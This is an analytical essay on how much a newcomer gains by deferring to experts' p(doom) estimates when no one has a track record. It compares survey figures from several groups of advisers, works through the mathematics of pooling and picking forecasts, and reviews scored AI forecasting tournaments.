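# How much accuracy deference buys on AI risk when no expert has a track record

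## The newcomer's question and the people who might be deferred to

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field concerns human extinction, the deaths of a large share of humanity, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who work on AI often state a probability for such a catastrophe, which insiders call p(doom). A newcomer weighing a career change or a donation will want a number too.

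Estimates of the probability of AI doom vary widely. Scribner (2026) collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put it at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20%, and adds that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no figure but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

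Some of this spread comes from wording. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. But a large gap remains when everyone answers the same question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise that brought together 22 people who disagreed. The "concerned" participants, all domain experts chosen for their professional knowledge of the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (generalists selected for high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mainly on geopolitics), put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is about 170 times the second. Averaging them doesn't settle much, since the ordinary average is about 10% and the geometric average is about 1.5%.

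### Deference and how forecasts get scores

Deferring to someone means moving your estimate toward theirs because they hold it, not because you have checked their reasons. A newcomer defers if they move toward 20% because Hinton believes something like it, but not if they work through the case for 20% and find it convincing.

The best reason to defer to someone is a track record, meaning a set of their past predictions checked against what happened. A track record requires resolved questions, which are questions whose answers are now known. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

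Suppose two forecasters answer three questions, which then resolve as follows.

| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared gap | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (1) | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | No (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Yes (1) | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Brier score | | | 0.097 | | 0.272 |

Ben came closer on two of the three questions and still did worse than someone who says 50% every time, because the scoring rule penalizes a confident miss heavily. If the third question had resolved the other way, Ben would have scored 0.005 and Ana 0.163. One outcome reverses the ranking, so a useful track record needs many questions.

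Because no expert on AI risk has a track record, the newcomer has to guess each expert's accuracy from proxies, which are observable traits such as seniority. A proxy's validity is its correlation with accuracy, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

### What makes someone an expert

Whether asking an expert gets around this problem depends on what "expert" means. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) says that an expert has more true beliefs about a domain, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also have a substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms, since slightly outdoing a badly misinformed public isn't enough. Finally, the expert must have the skill to find true answers to new questions, which matters here because AI catastrophe is a new question for everyone.

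In a second, reputational sense, an expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an expert. Grundmann, in a later chapter also titled *Experts*, rejects this definition because it leaves out unrecognised geniuses and includes charlatans. He also rejects a third account, which defines experts by their capacity to help laypeople by passing on true beliefs or knowledge. Some experts cannot teach at all, and a person who is wrong about most of a subject can still pass on a few truths.

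Only the truth-based account includes accuracy in the definition of an expert. A reputation consists of other people's beliefs, which may reflect accuracy or fame. Helpfulness depends on clear explanation as well as knowledge. Reputation or helpfulness might correlate with accuracy and so serve as a proxy for it, but someone would have to show the correlation.

Goldman separates the primary questions of a field (will AI cause a catastrophe?) from the secondary ones (what evidence and arguments exist, and what do prominent researchers think of them?). Someone who knows the secondary material thoroughly is an expert in a weak sense, even if they are wrong on the primary question. Nobody can yet find out who is right about AI catastrophe, so the only expertise on it that a newcomer or anyone else can verify is this weak kind, knowledge of the literature.

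The other refinement comes from Grundmann's case of Max, who knows no mathematics but has a brilliant mathematician friend who answers any question immediately. Max's mathematical beliefs are nearly always true, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann concludes that an expert must have more evidence than most people and reason better from it. For someone who only wants the right answer, Max is as good a source as his friend, but asking both gives no more information than asking one. Likewise, an adviser on AI risk who has simply adopted a respected colleague's estimate adds no information to it.

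### The candidate advisers

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work and how training them goes in practice, but they don't necessarily know the arguments about catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts. The main source for this group's views is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers with publications at leading AI venues. The survey was done in 2023, so its results are now dated. Its organisers ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

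*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the 2023 question on extinction or similar disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high answers. For the same paper, the audience at a Harvard event answered a close variant of the question before the event began, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who come to a talk on AI risk are self-selected, and a newcomer who learns about the subject at such talks will hear a very different "typical" opinion from one who asks around a machine-learning department.

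The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is a more recent survey, from May and June 2026. Its expert panel mixes computer scientists with economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so it doesn't isolate machine-learning researchers. The experts gave separate estimates, for slow and for rapid AI progress, of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

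AI safety researchers have usually spent far more time on the arguments than any other group, but many took up the work because they already found the arguments persuasive. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* asked attendees of a February 2026 summit how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment is before 2100, and published 59 responses. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range ran from 5% to 95%, so "defer to the safety researchers" gives a newcomer little guidance. The question also leaves room for interpretation, because it doesn't specify AI as the cause and it combines two outcomes. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

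Superforecasters have practice turning vague worries into probabilities and a measured record on other topics, but most lack technical knowledge of AI. They are less optimistic about AI than their reputation suggests. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller event, an AI-driven incident by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%. The 0.12% figure from 2023 therefore doesn't mean they think AI is harmless. Forecasters and experts also aren't two uniform groups. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey notes that estimates of AI extinction risk in a 2022 forecasting tournament ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

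AI company leaders see unreleased models and internal test results long before outsiders do. They also sell the product, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, suspects that talk of extinction serves the industry by drawing attention away from present harms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a range of 10% to 25% for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, without giving a probability.

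Some of their employees go further. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. CBS News reported this in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His claim is much stronger than Amodei's because it concerns a narrower event and a nearer date. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Both are safety researchers as well as company staff, so the groups overlap.

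| Group | Event | Estimate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no end date | Median 5% | 2023 (history) | Grace and colleagues |
| Mixed panel of AI experts | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) | 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, cause not specified | Median 25% | 2026 | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* |
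| Sceptics, mostly superforecasters | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 2023 (history) | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |
| AI company leaders | "Doom", variously defined | Amodei 10–25%, Musk about 20% | Press summary of 2026; statements of various dates | Scribner |

A newcomer in 2026 may well ask a chatbot instead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of asking 241 models from 33 developers. Models learn from human writing, including writing about p(doom), so their answers probably echo the views of the people in the table, which makes the models closer to Max than to his friend.

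### Why nobody has scored these forecasts

If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, anyone can check whether it rained on about thirty of them. Forecasts of a catastrophe that ends or permanently disempowers humanity can't be checked this way, because such a catastrophe can happen at most once. Most of these forecasts run to 2100, and nobody would be left to score them if humanity went extinct.

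It might seem that the years since a forecast should already count for something, because the catastrophe hasn't happened. They do count, but for very little. Take the two camps from 2023, at 20% and 0.12% by 2100, and assume that each spreads its risk evenly over the 77 years. About three and a half of those years have passed. The probability of getting through them safely is

- on the 20% view, $0.8^{3.5/77} \approx 0.990$
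- on the 0.12% view, $0.9988^{3.5/77} \approx 0.99995$

The ratio of the two, which measures how far survival should shift belief toward the sceptics, is about 1.01. Someone who began with even odds between the camps should now favour the sceptics by 50.25% to 49.75%. Even survival to 2100 would only raise the ratio to 0.9988/0.8, or about 1.25, which would turn even odds into roughly 56 to 44. The sceptics would then have the better Brier score, but they would have it four times out of five even if the true risk had been exactly 20%.

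The even spread is a simplification. Anyone who expects the danger to arrive only with much stronger systems will treat the quiet years so far as even weaker evidence. Survival can't be used to distinguish low estimates from moderate ones, but it does count against extreme near-term estimates. If one forecaster gave a 95% chance of extinction within ten years and another gave almost zero, surviving those ten years would favor the second forecast by about 20 to 1.

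The absence of scores means that no adviser has demonstrated accuracy on this question, but not that all hunches are equally good. Some critics go too far by inferring that the numbers are worthless. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, correctly points out that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and that no established field has a record of predicting one, and objects that stating a probability therefore claims an expertise nobody has. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Even without a proven adviser, the newcomer still has to decide what to do, and ignoring the risk is a decision that only makes sense if the probability is low.

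### Defer, or form one's own view?

The best argument for deferring comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and Lackey sets it out and then criticises it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do in some range of cases, and you have no other relevant information. If you follow the authority every time, your error rate falls to match theirs. If you only give their opinion some extra weight, you will sometimes overrule them, and in those cases you keep your own, higher error rate. In an illustration Lackey describes, people try to predict the colour of a light that flashes green 75% of the time. Always guessing green is right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on only 75% of the flashes, and if those guesses fall at random, they are right 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$).

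But the argument works only if you already know that the authority errs less than you do. The best reason to form your own view is that nobody can know this about authorities on AI catastrophe. Lackey, drawing on Sarah McGrath's work on moral disagreement, observes that experts are easiest to identify where some independent and uncontroversial check shows who gets things right. Where people disagree widely, they often also disagree about who the experts are. A newcomer who chooses to trust safety researchers over superforecasters is already taking a side in the dispute they hoped to avoid.

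Forming one's own view has the same defect, because the newcomer has no track record on AI catastrophe either, and starts with less information than any of the candidates. Goldman defines a novice as someone who lacks the confidence to judge between experts using their own opinions on the subject. The novice must look for other evidence, such as how well each side argues.

Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers whose testimony is one piece of evidence among others, not as authorities who replace one's own judgment. This makes deference a matter of degree. If a newcomer's initial estimate is 1% and an adviser's is 20%, giving the adviser's estimate a quarter of the weight yields 5.75%. The right weight depends on how much more accurate the adviser is likely to be than the newcomer.

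## How to calculate what deferring gains

Deference can make a newcomer's estimate more accurate in two ways. Pooling means averaging several informed estimates so that their errors partly cancel. Picking means working out which adviser is most accurate and following that one. Only picking requires ranking the advisers, and it is only as good as the ranking. Any ranking of advisers on AI catastrophe will be poor, so it matters how much of the benefit depends on ranking them.

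Both gains are reductions in error, which needs a definition when the event can happen at most once. Let $q$ be the probability that a perfect reasoner would give on today's evidence. A forecaster who states $f$ should expect a Brier score of

$$(f-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the squared error, which deference might lower. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can reduce. If $q$ is 10% and the forecaster says 20%, the squared error is 0.01 and the luck term is 0.09. Nobody knows $q$ for AI catastrophe, so the error sizes in the examples below are illustrative, and only the comparisons between them matter.

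### Combining two estimates

Suppose that the newcomer's errors average out to zero over many questions of the same kind, and so do the adviser's. Call the newcomer's average squared error $\sigma_n^2$ and the adviser's $\sigma_a^2$ (these are their error variances). Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and close to 1 if the two people nearly always go wrong together. If the newcomer puts weight $w$ on the adviser's estimate and $1-w$ on their own, the expected squared error of the combination is

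$$V(w) = (1-w)^2\sigma_n^2 + w^2\sigma_a^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_n\sigma_a$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight that minimises it:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_n^2 - \rho\,\sigma_n\sigma_a}{\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_n\sigma_a}$$

Suppose a newcomer has error variance 4, an adviser has error variance 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The product $\rho\,\sigma_n\sigma_a$ is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, so the best weight on the adviser's estimate is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1 − 2) = 1. The newcomer does best by adopting the adviser's estimate outright, which reduces their expected squared error from 4 to 1. If the adviser's error variance is also 4 and the correlation is unchanged, the best weight is one half and the error falls only to 3.

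| Newcomer's error variance | Adviser's error variance | Correlation | Best weight on the adviser | Error after combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 133% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 50% | 3.6 |

The rows with zero correlation are probably too optimistic. Armstrong notes in *Combining Forecasts* (2001) that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so.

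The 133% is correct. When two people tend to miss in the same direction and the newcomer misses by more, the adviser's estimate tends to lie between the newcomer's and the truth, so the best estimate lies beyond the adviser's. A newcomer at 1% with an adviser at 4% would end up at 5%. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this happens whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. (In the example that ratio is 1/2, so a correlation of 0.5 gives exactly 100%.) To act on this, a newcomer would need a good estimate of the correlation, which they don't have.

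The newcomer has to guess every input to the formula, and a wrong weight raises the expected squared error by $D(w-w^*)^2$, where $D$ is the average squared gap between the two people's estimates. Suppose the newcomer's guess at the weight is right on average and its misses are unrelated to the estimates themselves. The guess then does worse than a 50/50 split if its typical miss is larger than the distance between $w^*$ and 50%.

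When the adviser is far better than the newcomer, even a rough guess at the best weight improves on an even split. If the newcomer's error variance is 4, the adviser's is 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the adviser is 100%, which is 50 points from an even split. If the adviser's error variance is 3 instead, the best weight is 64%. Using exactly 64% rather than 50% lowers the combined estimate's error variance only from 2.62 to 2.55, and a newcomer whose guess at the weight is typically off by more than 14 points would do better to use an even split.

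*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of work, describes a "forecast combination puzzle" in which weights that should beat the simple average in theory repeatedly do worse in practice. Most explanations attribute this to errors in estimating the weights. Claeskens and colleagues add that if the weights depend on the forecasts themselves, the combination becomes biased even when every forecast in it is unbiased. A newcomer who trusts advisers more when their numbers are reassuringly low introduces this bias.

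Moderate mistakes about relative skill don't add much error, though. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, calculated the effect of misjudging your own accuracy relative to an adviser's. Suppose the newcomer overrates their relative accuracy by a factor of three and the errors are independent. If the two are equally good, each with an error variance of 4, the newcomer gives the adviser 25% of the weight instead of 50% and ends up with an error variance of 2.5 instead of 2. If the adviser is four times as accurate (error variance 1), the same overrating gives an error variance of 1.06, which is still better than the 1.25 from an even split.

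### Picking advisers by a proxy

So far there has been only one adviser. Now suppose that the newcomer ranks a large pool of advisers by a proxy, such as years of experience, and listens only to those at the top. The expected gain in accuracy over a random choice is

$$\text{gain} = r \times i \times s$$

Here $r$ is the validity of the proxy, and $s$ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across the pool of advisers. The selection intensity, $i$, is how many standard deviations above average the chosen advisers are on the proxy.

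The formula follows from the assumption that average accuracy rises with the proxy along a straight line. When both are measured in standard deviations, the slope of that line is the correlation $r$, so an adviser one standard deviation above average on the proxy is, on average, $r$ standard deviations above average in accuracy. The chosen group averages $i$ standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, so it averages $r \times i$ standard deviations above the mean in accuracy. Multiplying by $s$ converts this to the original units.

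If the proxy is normally distributed, selection intensity depends only on the fraction of experts the newcomer selects. Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, a table for students of animal breeding, gives 0.798 for the top half, 1.755 for the top tenth and 2.665 for the top hundredth. The gains, in standard deviations of accuracy, are as follows.

| Validity | Top half | Top tenth | Top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
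| 1 (perfect) | 0.80 | 1.76 | 2.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 1.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Being choosier doesn't make up for a bad proxy. At a validity of 0.1, even the top one in ten thousand (intensity 3.96) would be only 0.40 standard deviations better than average, which is a smaller gain than the top tenth would give at a validity of 0.3.

Breeders have the same problem, because they can't see an animal's genes. In Groen Kennisnet's *An example*, a breeder who wants faster Arabian horses selects the top tenth with an accuracy of 0.24. The genetic standard deviation is 3 seconds over 2,000 metres, so the predicted gain is 1.755 × 0.24 × 3, or about 1.3 seconds on a race of 117 seconds. Perfect knowledge of the genes would give 5.3 seconds. The accuracy of 0.24 is close to the median correlation of 0.20 that Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) report in *Talent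 Spotting in Crowd Prediction* for ways of spotting good forecasters without accuracy data.

In every column of the table, dividing the gain by the top entry gives the validity. Hubert Brogden, who worked on personnel selection for the US Army, proved that this holds generally. *A New Coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) defines the efficiency of a selection method as its gain over random selection divided by the gain from perfect selection, and restates his earlier proof that this ratio equals the validity. In one of its examples, 51 people average 4.00 on the outcome that matters. A pass-or-fail predictor selects 12 of them, who average 4.91. The best 12 average 6.02, so the predictor achieves a gain of 0.91 out of a possible 2.02, or 45%.

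The equality requires the straight-line assumption and also that the proxy and accuracy have distributions of the same shape. The second assumption could easily be false for forecasters, for example if most are about equally good and a few are terrible. A proxy might then help us avoid the terrible ones but not find the best. Brogden's ratio still works in such cases, but calculating it requires accuracy scores for the people in the pool, which we don't have for AI catastrophe.

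The spread $s$ matters as much as the validity. If the advisers' error variances average 4, with a standard deviation of 1, picking from the top tenth on the proxy lowers the expected squared error to 2.77 at a validity of 0.7, to 3.47 at 0.3 and to 3.82 at 0.1. Averaging two advisers drawn at random, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, lowers it to about 3. In this pool, picking by the proxy is therefore more accurate than averaging at a validity of 0.7, but less accurate at 0.3 or 0.1.

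### Choosing one adviser or averaging two

Averaging is hard to beat partly because the squared error of the average of two estimates $a$ and $b$ is exactly $(a-b)^2/4$ less than the average of their squared errors. This holds whatever the true value is, even if the advisers are biased or not independent.

The two camps from 2023, at 20% and 0.12%, make a good test. Their average is 10.06%.

- If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the camps will have Brier scores of 0.0400 and almost zero. Someone who picked a camp by tossing a coin can expect 0.0200, and someone who averaged them gets 0.0101.
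- If it does happen, the coin-tosser can expect 0.8188, and the averager gets 0.8089.

The saving is 0.0099 both times. The guarantee is weaker for other measures of error. Larrick and Soll (2006) show in *Intuitions about combining opinions* that, for measures such as the average absolute error, averaging must beat the average judge if the two estimates ever "bracket" the truth, meaning that they fall on opposite sides of it.

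But the average judge is easy to beat, and a newcomer who can tell which camp is better would prefer to follow that camp alone. Soll and Larrick modeled this choice in 2009. Their PAR model, which Bednarik and Schultze describe, has three inputs: the probability of spotting the more accurate person, the difference in accuracy between the two people, and the redundancy of their judgments, meaning how far they contain the same information.

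If two advisers' errors are independent, with variance 1 for the better adviser and $m$ for the worse, averaging their estimates gives an expected squared error of $(1+m)/4$. Choosing one adviser, with probability $p$ of picking the better one, gives $p + (1-p)m$. With variances of 1 and 9, averaging gives 2.5 and choosing gives $9 - 8p$, so choosing has the lower expected error only if $p$ is above 81%. With variances of 1 and 2.25, averaging gives 0.81, which is lower than the better adviser's own error of 1, so averaging is more accurate even if the newcomer knows for certain which adviser is better.

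Averaging the two advisers is as accurate as always choosing the better one when $(1+m)/4 = 1$, which gives $m = 3$. Choosing one adviser can therefore beat averaging only if the worse adviser's error variance is more than three times the better one's, however well you can tell them apart. Above that ratio, the chance of picking the better adviser needed to beat averaging falls as the gap widens, but it never drops below 75%, however bad the worse adviser is.

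Shared errors reduce the advantage of averaging because less of the error cancels. With variances of 1 and 9 and a correlation of 0.5, averaging gives a variance of 3.25, and the newcomer needs to pick the better forecaster only 72% of the time to do better by choosing. With variances of 1 and 2.25, averaging gives 1.19, slightly worse than the 1 from always picking the better forecaster. Since real forecasts usually have correlated errors, the figures for independent errors somewhat overstate the benefit of averaging. People still seem to choose too often. In four experiments by Soll and Larrick, participants chose one estimate in close to half of the cases and averaged in only about a fifth.

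A newcomer's chance of choosing the more accurate adviser depends on the validity of their proxy. Suppose that the advisers with error variances 1 and 9 are two standard deviations apart in accuracy, and that proxy and accuracy are both normally distributed. A newcomer who picks the adviser with the higher proxy score will be right 92% of the time at a validity of 0.7, 67% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.1. Only the first of these rates exceeds the 81% threshold.

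A third option is to give the favoured adviser more weight without dropping the other. The table compares all three when the advisers' errors are independent, with the best weight on the favoured adviser in brackets.

| Validity | Chance of favouring the better adviser | Error if the newcomer follows that adviser | Error from averaging | Error from the best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 92% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 (83%) |
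| 0.3 | 67% | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 (64%) |
| 0.1 | 56% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 (55%) |

A newcomer who picked between these two by tossing a coin would have an expected squared error of 5. Averaging their estimates halves that error and doesn't require knowing who is better. A proxy with a validity of 0.7 reduces it by another 1.1 points, one with a validity of 0.3 by only 0.2, and one with a validity of 0.1 by almost nothing. So without track records, the newcomer loses most of the gain from picking but keeps most of the gain from averaging.

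The last column beats the third in every row, which fits a more general finding. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) compared crowds with individuals under almost any pattern of skill, bias and correlation, and found that a weighted combination is almost always better than selecting the single best member, unless that member can be identified with certainty. Choosing the wrong person loses a lot of accuracy, while a weighted average always keeps some of the better person's estimate.

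Picking experts can still help when good records exist. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) used data from a US intelligence forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, selected the top 2% of its forecasters each season as an elite. Small crowds of elite forecasters beat crowds about three times as large drawn from everyone else. Finding these people took thousands of forecasters and hundreds of resolved questions over several years. The gain came from picking and pooling together, because the researchers compared crowds rather than individuals. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* similarly advises anyone with 30 to 100 opinions to choose from to rank people by past performance and average the best few. A newcomer to AI risk can average experts' opinions but has no track records to rank the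 experts by.

### What happens if all the advisers are biased

Most of these calculations assume that errors are unbiased, meaning that each person's overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the long run. The guarantee for averaging holds without this assumption, but it only shows that the average beats an adviser picked at random, not that it beats the newcomer.

Yaniv (2012) divides an estimate into the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Averaging shrinks the random errors but not a bias that everyone shares, because the average of estimates that are all 2 units too high is also 2 units too high. Expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so a shared bias of 2 adds 4 whether or not the estimates are averaged. If two equally good people have random errors with a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates lowers the expected squared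 error from 4 to 3 when there is no bias, and from 8 to 7 when they share a bias of 2. The reduction is 1 in both cases, but the shared bias makes it an eighth of the original error instead of a quarter.

*Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) proves that if everyone in a group has the same bias, the size of that bias doesn't affect how much good unequal weights improve on the plain average. Davis-Stober and colleagues found a compatible result when they reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which the experimenters had deliberately increased people's bias. The crowd's predictions weren't particularly accurate, but they were still better than an individual's.

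A worse case for the newcomer is a bias that the advisers share and the newcomer doesn't. If the adviser has a bias of $B$ and the errors are otherwise independent, the best weight on the adviser becomes

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_a^2 + B^2}$$

If the newcomer's error variance is 4, the expert's is 1, and neither is biased, the best weight on the expert's estimate is 80%, and the combined estimate has a mean squared error of 0.8. If the expert has a bias of 2, the best weight falls to 44% and the error rises to 2.2. A newcomer who doesn't know about the bias and keeps the weight at 80% gets an error of 3.4. One who defers completely gets 5, which is worse than the 4 they started with. Consulting more experts with the same bias doesn't fix this. Even with enough of them to cancel their random errors, full deference would leave an error of 4, the same as the newcomer's own.

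Bias is a serious worry with estimates of AI risk. Safety researchers may overestimate the risk, since many joined the field already convinced of it, and other groups may underestimate it for other reasons. The 2023 camps' estimates are too far apart for both to be unbiased. A track record would also let the newcomer measure each group's bias and subtract it.

Whether errors are unbiased also depends on the scale. If advisers are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, their errors balance as ratios, but an ordinary average of their probabilities will be too high. The geometric average would then be the better way to pool them. For the two camps it gives 1.5% instead of 10%, a far bigger change than most adjustments to the weights would make.

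Without track records, the newcomer's main protection against bias is to average the estimates of people who are likely to be wrong in different directions. If two advisers whose independent errors each have a variance of 1 are both biased upward by 2, the average of their estimates has an expected squared error of 4.5. If one is biased upward by 2 and the other downward by 2, the expected squared error is 0.5. This is a reason to average across the two camps rather than within one, though nobody can confirm that the truth lies between them.

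## Checking which predictions about AI have been scored

Nobody has scored a forecast of AI catastrophe, but since 2022 several groups have scored forecasts of what AI systems can do, how much people use them and how much money AI companies earn. These scores can't settle who is right about extinction, but they provide figures for how much the groups of advisers differ in accuracy and how much pooling forecasts helps, which the newcomer would otherwise have to guess.

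### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful exercise so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type, and then debated them in mixed groups. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they also gave participants an incentive to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

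By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The scores are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and to AI reaching gold-medal level by July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

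| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The four outcomes leave out the tournament's other AI questions, so they don't measure either group's accuracy on AI as a whole.

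The experts' lead on AI disappears when questions on other subjects are included. Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experts did worse on climate technology, for example. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts leaned towards faster technical progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their lead on AI could therefore reflect general optimism about technology rather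 than special insight into AI, though the AI and climate experts were probably mostly different people.

For the choice between pooling and picking, the tournament gives a fairly clear answer. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so a member of the public would have gained a lot by adopting almost any participant's forecasts. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly another 1 standard deviation over a typical individual. Knowing which group to listen to was worth at most 0.18. (Individuals within a group may differ much more than that, but a newcomer who goes by labels such as "superforecaster" can't capture those differences.)

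However, individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did slightly better than the no-change algorithm but no better than the trend algorithm. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, on short-run questions of this kind, a newcomer who extended the current trend would have done about as well as the experts.

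There is some evidence that crowds can beat a simple baseline when forecasting AI. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to people with good records. The analysis compared Metaculus with Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The smaller margin might mean that AI is harder to forecast, or that the site's AI questions were harder.

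### The survey of forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. It recruited 421 respondents, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and the survey's organisers scored the answers together.

Most respondents were on the worried side of the debate. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than humans would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. About 73% reported some experience in AI, and most of those had worked in it for five years or less.

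| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
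| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

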